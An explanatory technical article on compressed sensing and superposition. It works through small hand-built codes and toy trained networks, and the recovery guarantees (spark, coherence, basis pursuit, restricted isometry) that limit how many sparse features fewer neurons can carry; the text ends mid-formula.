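# Compressed Sensing and Sparse Recovery in Neural Codes with More Variables than Neurons

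## How fewer neurons than variables can carry the variables' values

Compressed sensing is a branch of signal processing that studies how to recover a long list of numbers from a much shorter list of measurements. In general this is impossible, because many long lists yield the same measurements. It becomes possible when most of the numbers are zero, even if nobody knows in advance which ones. Engineers use the idea in medical imaging. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers use it to explain how a group of biological or artificial neurons could carry the values of more variables than it has neurons.

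The variables that neurons represent are usually called features in trained networks. A variable might be the amount of one odorant in the air, in the case of the nose, or whether a text is in French or mentions a dog, in the case of a language model. Few variables are active at once. A sentence involves only a tiny part of what language can express, so a code that gave every variable its own neuron would leave nearly all the neurons silent nearly all the time. A code in which variables share neurons can use far fewer of them, but it becomes ambiguous when too many variables are active together.

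The idea draws on visual neuroscience and on the theory of recovery from signal processing. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field described patches of natural photographs as sums of basic patterns, and used an algorithm to adjust 192 patterns until each patch needed only a few. Most of the patterns became localised and oriented, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. Their *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) considered the case of more patterns than input dimensions. Neurons represent the patterns in these models, so the input is the compact representation, whereas in a code with more variables than neurons, the neurons are. In signal processing, Candes, Romberg and Tao's *Robust Uncertainty Principles* (2004) reconstructed a standard test image exactly from samples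 of its Fourier transform along 22 lines, and proved conditions under which sparse signals can be reconstructed this way. Donoho's *Compressed Sensing* (2006) showed that most random choices of measurements are close to the best possible. Ganguli and Sompolinsky's *Compressed sensing, sparsity, and dimensionality in neuronal information processing and data analysis* (2012) reviewed these methods for neuroscientists, both as tools for handling data and as a possible account of what brains do. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small artificial networks on synthetic sparse data and found that the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

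### More unknowns than equations

Write x for the list of the m variables' values and y for the list of the d neurons' activities, the activation vector. In a linear code each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the variables:

y = Ax

Here A is a table of weights with d rows and m columns. Column j is the activation that one unit of variable j produces on its own, and it is that variable's direction in activation space. Researchers call A the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) uses the same equation for language models, where d is typically in the thousands and m is much larger. When m is greater than d, there are more unknowns than equations, so y alone cannot determine x.

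An invented example with two neurons and three odours shows the difficulty and the way out. Neuron 1 responds equally to lemon and smoke, neuron 2 equally to mint and smoke:

y₁ = lemon + smoke
y₂ = mint + smoke

The columns of A are (1, 0) for lemon, (0, 1) for mint and (1, 1) for smoke. Suppose the activation is (3, 3). Smoke alone at 3 would produce it, but lemon and mint at 3 each would too, as would lemon at 2, mint at 2 and smoke at 1. In general, a mixture with lemon and mint each at 3 − t and smoke at t produces (3, 3) for any number t. The amount of an odour can't be negative, but this still allows every t from 0 to 3.

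Now suppose that at most one odour is present. Lemon alone gives activations of the form (c, 0), mint alone (0, c) and smoke alone (c, c), so (3, 3) can only mean smoke at 3. The set of active variables is the support of x, and x is k-sparse if its support has at most k members; here k = 1. Two inputs produce the same activations exactly when A maps their difference to zero, and this A maps only the multiples of (1, 1, −1) to zero. Every nonzero multiple has three nonzero entries, but two 1-sparse inputs differ in at most two entries, so different 1-sparse inputs always produce different activations. This fails for k = 2, since lemon plus mint at equal levels is 2-sparse and produces the same activations as smoke alone. The exact recovery theorems of compressed sensing address how large k may be in bigger codes.

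The hard part is finding the support. Candes, Romberg and Tao (2005) point out in *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* that anyone who knew the support in advance could compute the values by ordinary least squares.

Only some violations of the sparsity assumption can be detected from the activation. An activation of (3, 1) fits no single odour, so at least two must be present. But lemon and mint at 3 each produce an activation that fits smoke alone, so a procedure that assumes one odour will wrongly identify smoke, and nothing in the activation will show the error.

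Sparsity also limits what the code can represent. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours, giving red, green and blue three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. A dark red with red, green and blue amounts of (1/3, 0, 0) then has the same activation as a salmon pink with (1, 2/3, 2/3). If a colour may contain at most two of the three primaries, each activation corresponds to only one colour, but the code can no longer represent salmon or white, which need all three.

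### When an activation determines a variable

These examples all depend on which inputs count as possible. Let S be the set of these admissible inputs, which may contain every list of m numbers, only the nonnegative ones, or only the k-sparse ones. If a variable has the same value in every member of S that A maps to a given activation y, then y determines that variable relative to S. The variable is determinate relative to S if this holds for every activation that members of S can produce, which means that no two admissible inputs with different values of the variable share an activation. Donoho sets up the reconstruction problem in much the same way, by intersecting the set of objects that could have produced the data with the class of objects under study.

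The definition applies to each variable separately and to any quantity computed from the variables. In the odour code, the difference between lemon and mint always equals y₁ − y₂, so it is determinate even with no restriction on the inputs, although none of the three individual odours is. Whether the odours can be recovered may also depend on the activation. If amounts cannot be negative, the activation (3, 0) determines all three amounts, because a silent neuron 2 rules out both mint and smoke, while (3, 3) determines none of them. Partial recovery also has practical uses outside neuroscience. *Fundamental performance limits for ideal decoders in high-dimensional linear inverse problems* (2013) extends the theory of ideal decoders to cases where someone wants only one part of the unknown, such as one instrument in a musical recording.

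Removing inputs from S, the set of admissible inputs, can make more variables determinate and never makes a determinate variable indeterminate. If S contains only one input, every variable is determinate, but an observer learns nothing new from the neurons. The strength of a claim that a code carries determinate values therefore depends on how well the choice of S is justified.

A weaker notion requires a probability distribution over inputs, not just a set of them. An activation carries probabilistic information about a variable if learning the activation changes the probabilities of the variable's values. Suppose each odour is independently present at strength 1 with probability p, and otherwise absent. The eight possible mixtures yield seven activations, and only (1, 1) is ambiguous, because it comes from either smoke alone or lemon and mint together. Smoke alone has probability p(1 −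 p)², and lemon with mint but no smoke has probability p²(1 − p). Given the activation (1, 1), the probability that smoke is present is the first of these divided by their sum, which simplifies to 1 − p.

When p is 0.1, the activation raises the probability of smoke from 0.1 to 0.9. When p is 0.5, the probability stays at 0.5, so the activation is no evidence about smoke. When p is 0.9, the activation lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1. The neurons, weights and activation are the same in all three cases, so what the activation is evidence for depends on the distribution of inputs.

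Probabilistic information is a weak requirement, since any shift in the probabilities satisfies it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranks six senses in which a network can represent a feature. The weakest, which is closely related to probabilistic information, requires only that some decoder predict the feature better than a predictor that ignores the activations. The next requires a decoder of a stated type to recover the feature's value to within a stated tolerance.

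### What a claim of recovery has to fix

A decoder is any procedure that estimates x from y. Determinacy requires only that some correct rule from activations to values exists, not that an experimenter or the next layer of neurons could carry it out. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, use a more specific criterion. They count a feature as recovered if a particular decoder gives its value with an error below ε on every input in a set S. A claim about actual recovery must specify four things: the dictionary that turns inputs into activations, the admissible inputs or their distribution, the decoder, and the permitted error. Donoho had already worked with counterparts of all four, which he took from an older theory of optimal recovery.

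The designer of an engineered sensing system chooses the dictionary and so knows it, but a trained network's dictionary is usually unknown. Peng and colleagues stress that even its number of columns is unknown. The choice of dictionary matters because it determines what the variables are. Peng and colleagues imagine someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins one word for the pair. This saves a word when the two appear together, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, one for the pair and another to cancel the sidewalk.

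A uniform guarantee means that the decoder works on every input in a given set. Other guarantees assume a distribution of inputs and mean that the decoder works on most draws or well on average. How sparse the variables must be can differ a great deal between the two kinds. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study a one-step decoder that multiplies y by the transpose of the dictionary, adds a constant to each entry and sets negative results to zero. For on-or-off variables that are active at random, and suitable dictionaries, it identifies the support with high probability when the expected number of active variables is up to the order of d/log m. Their guarantees that it succeeds on every possible support extend only to the order of √d active variables.

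The simplest decoder is linear. It estimates a variable by a weighted sum of the neurons' activities. Other active variables generally contribute to this sum too, and their contribution is called interference. For example, neuron 1's activity alone can serve as an estimate of lemon, but smoke adds to it. Subtracting neuron 2's activity cancels smoke's contribution, but then mint lowers the estimate. No linear readout of lemon can avoid interference from both smoke and mint, because lemon's direction (1, 0) is smoke's direction minus mint's. Any weighted sum that is zero for both smoke and mint is therefore zero for lemon too.

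A nonlinear decoder can exploit sparsity. In the example of on-or-off odours, the decoder can report smoke alone for (1, 1) and the only mixture that fits for any other response. It is then wrong only when lemon and mint are present without smoke. Shi and colleagues score a decoder by R², which is one minus the ratio of its mean squared error to the variance of the variable. This decoder scores 1 − p for each of the three odours, which is 0.9 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. The best linear decoder scores 2/3 whatever p is, so sparsity doesn't improve it, but it beats the nonlinear decoder when p is above one third.

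Whether 0.9 counts as success depends on the permitted error. At p = 0.1, the nonlinear decoder meets a standard that allows an average squared error of a tenth of the variance, but it does not satisfy a uniform guarantee of exact recovery, because it gets every odour wrong on one of the eight mixtures. Real activations are also noisy, and Candes and colleagues argue that an error proportional to the noise is the best one can hope for from noisy measurements.

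Elhage and colleagues, who made the term "superposition" standard for trained networks, use it for any representation with more features than dimensions. Shi and colleagues require overlapping feature directions and a single decoder that recovers each feature to the chosen tolerance. Together, these definitions make superposition the representation of more features than dimensions along overlapping directions from which some decoder can still recover them. A neuron can respond to several variables without superposition. For example, if two neurons store two variables along perpendicular directions, both at 45 degrees to the neurons' own axes, each variable drives both neurons, but a rotation separates the variables with no loss.

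The dependence on background assumptions is harmless for an engineer, who knows what kind of signal to expect and builds the decoder to suit. Candes and colleagues, for example, describe their incomplete measurements as "not enough information by itself", and supply the rest by assuming that the signal has a small support (few nonzero entries). A brain area or a layer of a language model comes with no specification of what signals to expect. Elhage and colleagues note that when features are less sparse than the code can tolerate, one activation has several possible reconstructions, and the equation y = Ax doesn't specify how sparse the inputs are. This leaves open whether a packed activation carries determinate information about its variables by itself, or only once someone has specified a distribution of inputs and a sparsity regime (the range of k, or of activation probabilities, that inputs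 may have).

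## Two features in one neuron and three in two, by hand and in trained networks

The smallest code with more variables than neurons has two features and one neuron. Suppose that each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and that the neuron's activity is the difference between them:

y = x₁ − x₂

The dictionary is the single row (1, −1), so the features have opposite directions on the same line. Elhage and colleagues call such features an antipodal pair. The activation is 1 when only the first feature is active, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are. All the code's errors occur because those last two cases have the same activation.

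### Two features in one neuron

Shi and colleagues use this code to compare decoders. One uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function common in neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The decoder estimates x₁ as ReLU(y) and x₂ as ReLU(−y). These estimates are correct for three of the four inputs, but when both features are active, both estimates are 0, an error of 1 for each.

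If the features are active independently, each with probability p, then both are active with probability p², which is also the mean squared error for each feature. The variance of an on-or-off feature is p(1 − p), so the decoder's score is

R² = 1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.99 at p = 0.01, 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0 at p = 0.5, where the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average.

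The best linear estimate of x₁ is p + y/2, and its R² is the squared correlation between x₁ and y. Both features contribute the same variance to y, so R² is 1/2 for every p. Greater sparsity does not raise it because the feature becomes rarer at the same rate as the interference. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low score from a linear readout does not mean that a feature is missing from the activations.

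The ReLU decoder beats the linear one only when p is below 1/3, and neither is the best possible. The activations 1 and −1 leave no doubt about the input. For y = 0, a decoder minimises its squared error by reporting the probability that both features are active:

P(both active | y = 0) = p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]

The probability that both features are present when the neuron is silent is about 0.0001 at p = 0.01, 0.012 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. A silent neuron is therefore nearly conclusive evidence that both features are absent at p = 0.01, but at p = 0.5 they are equally likely to be both present or both absent. A decoder that reports this probability scores 0.890 at p = 0.1, hardly more than the ReLU decoder's 0.889. At p = 0.5 it scores 0.5, and no decoder can do better because the neuron's output does not contain the remaining information.

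The probability that both features are active given y = 0 depends on how often they occur together as well as on how often each is active. Suppose each is active on a tenth of inputs. If they are independent, all four inputs are admissible, so y determines only the difference between the features, and the probability is 0.012. If they never occur together, the input (1, 1) is excluded, so the probability is zero and y determines both features exactly. If they always occur together, y is always 0, so the probability stays at 0.1 and y gives no information about either feature.

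If each feature can take any value from 0 to 1, more activations are ambiguous. For example, y = 0.3 could come from the first feature alone at 0.3, or from the first at 0.5 and the second at 0.2. If the features are independent and their active values are uniformly distributed, the probability that both are active given y = 0.3 is 0.7p/(0.7p + 1 − p), which is about 0.007 at p = 0.01 and 0.41 at p = 0.5. The ReLU decoder outputs 0.3 for the first feature and 0 for the second whether or not both are active.

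Sharing the neuron is worth these errors if it does better than giving the neuron to one feature and dropping the other. If the decoder always outputs 0 for the dropped on-or-off feature, the total squared error is p, against 2p² for the antipodal pair, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. Shi and colleagues note that it is better to output the dropped feature's average. This reduces the error to p(1 − p), and the pair with its ReLU decoder is then better only when p is below 1/3.

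### Three features in two neurons

With a second neuron, three features can have directions 120 degrees apart, as in the colour example of Ivanitskiy and colleagues:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The inner product of any two of these directions is −1/2. The ReLU decoder takes the inner product of y with each direction and sets negative results to zero. If only the first feature is active, at strength t, the inner products are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the decoder returns (t, 0, 0). Recovery is exact for every nonnegative t, and the same is true when only the second or only the third feature is active.

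However, the three directions add up to zero. When all three features are active at the same strength t, the activation is (0, 0), the same as when none is active. If both inputs are allowed, no decoder can distinguish them, and the error can be arbitrarily large because t can be.

When two features are active, with strengths a and b, the inner products are a − b/2, b − a/2 and −(a + b)/2. The ReLU decoder underestimates both features, halving them when they are equally strong, and it misses the weaker one entirely when the other is at least twice as strong. Yet the activation still determines both, as it did for colours with at most two primaries. Multiplying the three inner products by 2/3 and then subtracting the smallest result from all three gives (a, b, 0). For any input, this procedure returns each feature's value minus the smallest of the three values, so it is exact whenever at least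 one feature is off. The procedure works because it compares the three inner products, while the ReLU decoder treats each separately.

The procedure also requires values to be nonnegative. If negative values were allowed, setting the first feature to t would produce the same activation as setting the second and third both to −t.

For independent on-or-off features, the same kind of calculation as before gives these values of R² for each feature:

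| Code and decoder | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two in one, ReLU | 0.990 | 0.889 | 0 |
| Two in one, best linear | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Three in two, ReLU | 0.995 | 0.939 | 0.250 |
| Three in two, subtracting the smallest | 0.9999 | 0.989 | 0.500 |
| Three in two, best linear | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The subtraction decoder fails only when all three features are active, which has probability p³. The ReLU decoder scores lower at small p almost entirely because of inputs with two active features, where the information is present but the decoder does not extract it.

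### What small trained networks stored

A person chose the directions in these examples. Elhage and colleagues asked in 2022 whether training would produce similar codes. They generated inputs in which each feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Their network compressed the m features into d neurons and reconstructed them:

y = Ax, x̂ = ReLU(Aᵀy + b)

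Training adjusted the dictionary A and the list of constants b to minimise the average of the weighted squared error

Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. Since the researchers generated the features themselves, they could see exactly which ones the network had stored and in which directions.

In one experiment, a network had two neurons for five features of decreasing importance. When all features were always active, it gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. A comparison network without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had neurons, however sparse the inputs were.

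Elhage and colleagues explain the difference by separating the loss according to how many features are active. As inputs become sparser, most have one active feature or none. When a single feature is active, it adds to the readout of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. If the inner product is negative, the ReLU removes this addition without causing error. If it is slightly positive, a negative constant in b can push the sum below zero, but the same constant shrinks the estimates of active features, so larger weights are needed to compensate. Two features with opposite directions therefore cause error only when both are active.

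The researchers mapped these outcomes in a phase diagram, a type of chart from physics that shows which state a system takes under which conditions. For two features and one neuron, they varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the probability of activity from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. They also calculated the losses of three candidate codes: one that stores only the first feature, one that stores only the second, and the antipodal pair. The code with the lowest loss changes abruptly where two loss curves cross, and the trained networks showed a similarly sharp change.

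A simplified version with on-or-off features, each on with probability p, shows why importance matters. Suppose the first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I, and the decoder reports a dropped feature as absent. Storing only the first gives an expected loss of Ip, storing only the second gives p, and storing both as an antipodal pair gives (1 + I)p². The pair has the lowest loss when p is below the smaller of 1/(1 + I) and I/(1 + I). This threshold is 1/2 for equally important features and 1/11 when one is ten times as important as the other.

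The three candidates are not the only possible solutions. Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved the two-feature network exactly with b set to zero, in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper. When the features are both important and not very sparse, the best weights can be about 1/√2 for each. The neuron then stores only the features' sum, from which the individual features cannot be recovered. McGrath called this the "confused feature" regime.

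In larger networks the features formed recurring geometric shapes. To describe them, the researchers defined a feature's dimensionality, which measures what fraction of a dimension it has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(âᵢ · aⱼ)²

Here aᵢ is the direction of feature i and âᵢ is that direction scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all others has dimensionality 1. Each member of an antipodal pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each of three features at 120 degrees has 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. In networks with 400 equally important and equally sparse features and 30 neurons, dimensionalities clustered at 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms. Separate shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features interfered only with others in the same shape. The researchers suspected that this regular geometry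 was at least partly specific to their model.

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) ran a much larger version of the experiment in *Emergent phases of superposition*, training the network on 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were active on average. In narrow networks, some features had substantial direction vectors and the rest had vectors close to zero, although all the features had the same statistics. As neurons were added, more features gained substantial vectors, until all of them had one. Even the narrow networks stored more features than they had neurons. A shortage of neurons therefore removed some features from the code instead of making every feature slightly less accurate. When the features differed in how often they were active, the frequent ones were more likely to be stored.

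### How far the comparison with compressed sensing goes

Elhage and colleagues describe their network as solving much the same problem as compressed sensing with a weaker decoder. A compressed-sensing algorithm may run any computation on the activation, whereas the network applies one linear map and one ReLU. The limits of compressed sensing therefore also cap how many features the network can pack into a given number of neurons, since the network can't recover features that no algorithm can recover. Guo and colleagues found that, in training, the number of neurons needed to store every feature grew in proportion to the average number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor, as in the classical bound.

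The formal link is narrower than this suggests. The theorem by Elhage and colleagues assumes that the network reconstructs all the inputs in question with a small error, and that the dictionary has the restricted isometry property, meaning it roughly preserves the length of every k-sparse vector. A dictionary with an antipodal pair lacks this property for any k of 2 or more, because the two features cancel to zero when both equal 1. The theorem therefore does not apply to such codes beyond k = 1, although antipodal pairs were among the most common arrangements that training produced.

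This happened because training minimised the average loss. At p = 0.01, an antipodal pair fails completely on one input in ten thousand, which hardly affects that average. A uniform guarantee must cover every 2-sparse input, so it would rule the code out. Elhage and colleagues also note that their phase changes resemble those of compressed sensing, where recovery shifts sharply from almost certain to almost impossible. They call the parallel "suspicious" but leave it unexplained, because the phase changes in compressed sensing concern recovery of the whole input, while theirs concern single features.

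### Sparsity and the fourth moment

In the same year, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, analysed a network that they could solve exactly. Its task is to compute a single number, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the results and a constant. With fewer neurons than features, overlapping directions introduce false terms, the products of different features. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, and the best choice of the constant, the expected squared error is

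(κ − 1) Σ(‖aᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ(aᵢ · aⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different features. The kurtosis κ is the average of xᵢ⁴, the fourth moment, and it is large when a feature is usually near zero and occasionally far from it. The first part of the error penalises wrong weights on the true terms, and the second penalises overlap. A high kurtosis makes the first part weigh more, so that overlap becomes a price worth paying.

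The threshold is κ = 3, the kurtosis of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. At or below it, the best network gives each feature either a whole dimension or none. Above it, the first fraction of a dimension given to a feature reduces the error more than later fractions do, and features of similar importance share dimensions. Shi and colleagues show that the fraction of a dimension given to a feature, which Scherlis and colleagues call capacity, is the same quantity as Elhage and colleagues' dimensionality.

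Sparsity raises the kurtosis κ, because the kurtosis of a feature that is active with probability p is that of its active values divided by p. The distribution of the active values also matters. If they are uniformly distributed on both sides of zero, sharing can help when features are active less than 60% of the time. If they are always +1 or −1 (before rescaling to variance 1), features have to be active less than a third of the time. For example, when every feature is active half the time, κ is 3.6 in the uniform case, so sharing can help, but only 2 in the ±1 case, so it cannot.

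A feature's importance then determines whether it shares dimensions with other features. Suppose a network has six features and three neurons, the feature values are uniformly distributed, and each feature is active a fifth of the time, so that κ = 9. If five of the features have importance 1, Scherlis and colleagues' formulas imply that the sixth shares dimensions when its importance is between about 0.36 and 1.82. Below that range the network does not represent the sixth feature, and above that range the feature gets its own dimension. At κ = 3 the range shrinks to a single point.

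These exact results hold only for this task, which never requires the network to recover a feature's value. Scherlis and colleagues also trained networks with other activation functions, including ReLU, and found the same general pattern of abrupt choices at mild sparsity and shared dimensions at greater sparsity. Elhage and colleagues' networks often assigned exactly half a dimension to a feature, which indicates an antipodal pair, while Scherlis and colleagues' networks varied the fraction smoothly and spread each shared feature over many neurons. Sparsity encourages packing in both models, but the task and the distribution of values determine how sparse the features must be and which geometry results.

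### When correlated features help one another

Most of these results assume independent features. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on features that tended to occur together. When there was room, the networks tended to give these features perpendicular directions. With less room, the directions were side by side, and with still less, the features merged into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, which causes no error, as in the two-feature example.

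Merging two features can be the right choice if they always have equal values. Suppose one neuron stores the scaled sum y = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and the decoder multiplies y by 1/√2 to estimate each feature. Both estimates are then (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is exact when the features are equal, even though half of each estimate is interference from the other feature. An antipodal pair would be useless here because its neuron would always output zero. But if the first feature occurs alone at strength 1, the decoder of the sum estimates both features as 1/2.

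Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed that this kind of helpful interference matters for real text. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of about 1.6 million Wikipedia passages, and trained Elhage and colleagues' network to compress and reconstruct the resulting word lists. The features were words, correlated as they are in ordinary writing. When a few patterns account for most of the variation in the data, a network can store those patterns and rebuild each word partly from the words that usually accompany it.

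Such a code also needs smaller weights. For the pure forms of the two strategies, Prieto and colleagues calculate that filtering out interference requires a total squared weight of about m, the number of features, while storing d patterns requires only d. As this suggests, they found more clustering of related words in networks with few neurons and in networks whose training penalised large weights. The months of the year formed a circle, consistent with neighbouring months tending to occur in the same passages. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a linear decoder recovered them with an R² of 0.98. The limit of 1/2 in the two-feature example does not apply here because it assumed that the features were independent.

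Both strategies operated in the same 800-neuron network. Using a recovery threshold of 0.5, Prieto and colleagues found that the 522 most frequent words were linearly recoverable despite overlapping, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. The word "December" added to the estimate of "Christmas", while the ReLU and a negative constant kept related words from triggering false reports when the target word was absent.

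A readout can depend heavily on context, as the names associated with the Beatles show. The network reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames with R² above 0.5 on passages it had not seen in training, but R² fell to almost zero when it received each word alone. The surrounding words improved the estimate for 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". A single active word is the sparsest nonempty input and was the easiest to decode in the examples with independent features, but here it was among the hardest because the network had learned to rely on the surrounding words.

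## Random projections decoded by searching for the sparsest explanation

Compressed sensing usually starts from random directions, unlike the trained networks of the last section, which learned theirs. The decoder is given the dictionary A and searches for the sparsest x that satisfies y = Ax. A brain area receiving such signals might first have to learn A. The theory limits how many variables can be active at once, both when decoding must work for every sufficiently sparse x and when it may fail for a few.

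### When only one sparse explanation exists

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them is zero with at least one nonzero weight. The word blends "sparse" and "rank", according to the survey *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012). Different k-sparse inputs always produce different activations exactly when the spark is greater than 2k, which means that every set of 2k columns is linearly independent.

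The following proof is much like the one in the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026). If two different k-sparse inputs x and x′ have the same activation, then A(x − x′) = 0. Since x − x′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, at most 2k columns have a weighted sum of zero, so the spark is at most 2k. Conversely, suppose that 2k or fewer columns, with nonzero weights, have a weighted sum of zero. We can split the weights into two groups of at most k and use the first group as one input and the second group, with its signs reversed, as another. These are two different k-sparse inputs with the same activation.

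The code for lemon, mint and smoke has spark 3, so its activations determine a single odour but not always a pair. The spark condition can be too strict because it allows negative values. Three directions at 120 degrees also have spark 3, but two neurons determined two active features there because the amounts could not be negative.

Any d + 1 columns of length d are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1. Columns with random Gaussian entries reach this maximum with probability 1, and the activation then determines every k-sparse input for k up to d/2. Without noise, 2k neurons are therefore enough regardless of how many variables they encode, and fewer than 2k are never enough.

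This result is hard to use in practice. *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* (Donoho and Tanner, 2005) points out that a decoder would in general have to try the possible sets of k columns until it found one that fits. For 100 active variables among ten million, there are about 10⁵⁴² such sets. Finding the sparsest explanation is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP.

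The other weakness is sensitivity to noise. Two neurons can identify one active variable among 1,000 if the variables' directions are evenly spaced around half a circle, since no two directions lie on the same line. But neighbouring directions are then only 0.18 degrees apart, so noise of about 0.16% of the activation's length can make the wrong variable fit best.

When k exceeds d/2, the guarantee fails for some inputs, but these are rare. With three neurons, each pair of variables can produce the activations in one plane, and the planes of two different pairs meet in a line. An activation has two different 2-sparse explanations only if it lies on such a line. *Spark Level Sparsity and the ℓ₁ Tail Minimization* (2016) proves more generally that if any d columns are independent and k is between d/2 and d, almost every k-sparse input is the only k-sparse explanation of its activation. If the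 active values come from a continuous distribution, the exceptions have probability zero. Some variables are therefore not determinate relative to the set of all k-sparse inputs, even though almost every activation determines them.

### What the overlaps between pairs of directions guarantee

The spark is hard to compute, so researchers also use a cruder measure called the coherence, μ. It is the largest absolute inner product between two different columns after every column is scaled to length 1.

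A small coherence guarantees a large spark. If Ah = 0, column i times hᵢ must cancel the rest of the sum. Taking the inner product with column i gives

|hᵢ| ≤ μ Σⱼ≠ᵢ |hⱼ|

Let hᵢ be the largest entry of h in absolute value, and let s be the number of nonzero entries. The right-hand side is at most μ(s − 1)|hᵢ|, so s is at least 1 + 1/μ. Every dependent set of columns therefore contains at least 1 + 1/μ columns, and the activation determines every k-sparse input with k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

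Coherence cannot be arbitrarily small when there are more columns than dimensions. The survey *Deterministic Sensing Matrices in Compressive Sensing* gives the standard limit, the Welch bound:

μ ≥ √[(m − d)/(d(m − 1))]

When m is much larger than d, the smallest possible coherence is close to 1/√d, so the coherence bound guarantees recovery of at most about √d/2 active variables, or 32 for 4,096 neurons. Among ten million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the largest overlap is about 0.12, which lowers the guarantee to four active variables. The bound is so low because it assumes that every overlap is as large as the largest one and that they all add with the same sign.

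### Replacing the search with a linear program

Basis pursuit, also called ℓ₁ minimisation, avoids the search through supports. Among all x that satisfy y = Ax, it picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum:

minimise Σ|xᵢ| subject to Ax = y

This is a linear program, a type of problem that computers can solve efficiently even when it has many variables.

In the odour code, every explanation of the activation (3, 3) has the form (3 − t, 3 − t, t), where the entries are the amounts of lemon, mint and smoke. Their absolute values add up to 2|3 − t| + |t|. This sum is 6 at t = 0, 4 at t = 2, and reaches its minimum of 3 at t = 3. Basis pursuit therefore returns smoke alone at 3, which is also the sparsest explanation.

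The sparsest explanation and the one with the smallest sum can differ. Suppose smoke drives the neurons more weakly, with direction (0.4, 0.4). Smoke at 5 then produces (2, 2), and so do lemon and mint at 2 each. Smoke alone is still the only 1-sparse explanation, but its sum is 5 and the mixture's is 4, so basis pursuit returns lemon and mint. Scaling the columns to equal length corrects the error in this case.

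Basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse input x if and only if A has the nullspace property, which requires that for every nonzero h with Ah = 0, the k largest absolute values in h make up less than half of the sum of all absolute values in h (Tillmann and Pfetsch, 2012, *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property*). Any other explanation has the form x + h. Changing x to x + h lowers the sum of absolute values on the active variables by at most the sum of |h| there, and raises it on the inactive variables by the sum of |h| there. The property ensures that the increase is larger, so x has the smallest total. In the original odour code, h is a multiple of (1, 1, −1), and its largest entry is a third of the total, so basis pursuit recovers every odour presented alone. With weak smoke, h is a multiple of (0.4, 0.4, −1), and its largest entry is more than half of the total,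 so basis pursuit fails to recover some odours presented alone.

The coherence argument also applies here, because it limits each |hᵢ| to a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total. Any k of these entries therefore make up less than half of the total if k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. This is the same limit as before, and when k is below it, basis pursuit finds the unique sparsest explanation.

*Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (Advani, Lahiri and Ganguli, 2013) mentions proposals that neural circuits for vision and smell run such a decoder, performing ℓ₁ minimisation by gradient descent in many small steps. It also reviews a faster algorithm whose equations resemble those of a neural network in which each neuron's activity depends partly on its own history.

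### How many random directions suffice

To get past √d, a guarantee has to consider whole groups of columns. A dictionary has the restricted isometry property of order k, with constant δ, if

(1 − δ)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Ax‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖x‖²

for every k-sparse x, where ‖x‖ is the length of x. The smallest such constant is δₖ. If δ₂ₖ is less than 1, no nonzero 2k-sparse vector maps to zero, so the spark is greater than 2k. The property also does something that the spark condition does not: it keeps the activations of two k-sparse inputs apart in proportion to the distance between the inputs. Tillmann and Pfetsch cite a well-known theorem that basis pursuit recovers every k-sparse input if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

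Random dictionaries have this property with high probability once

d ≥ C · k · ln(m/k)

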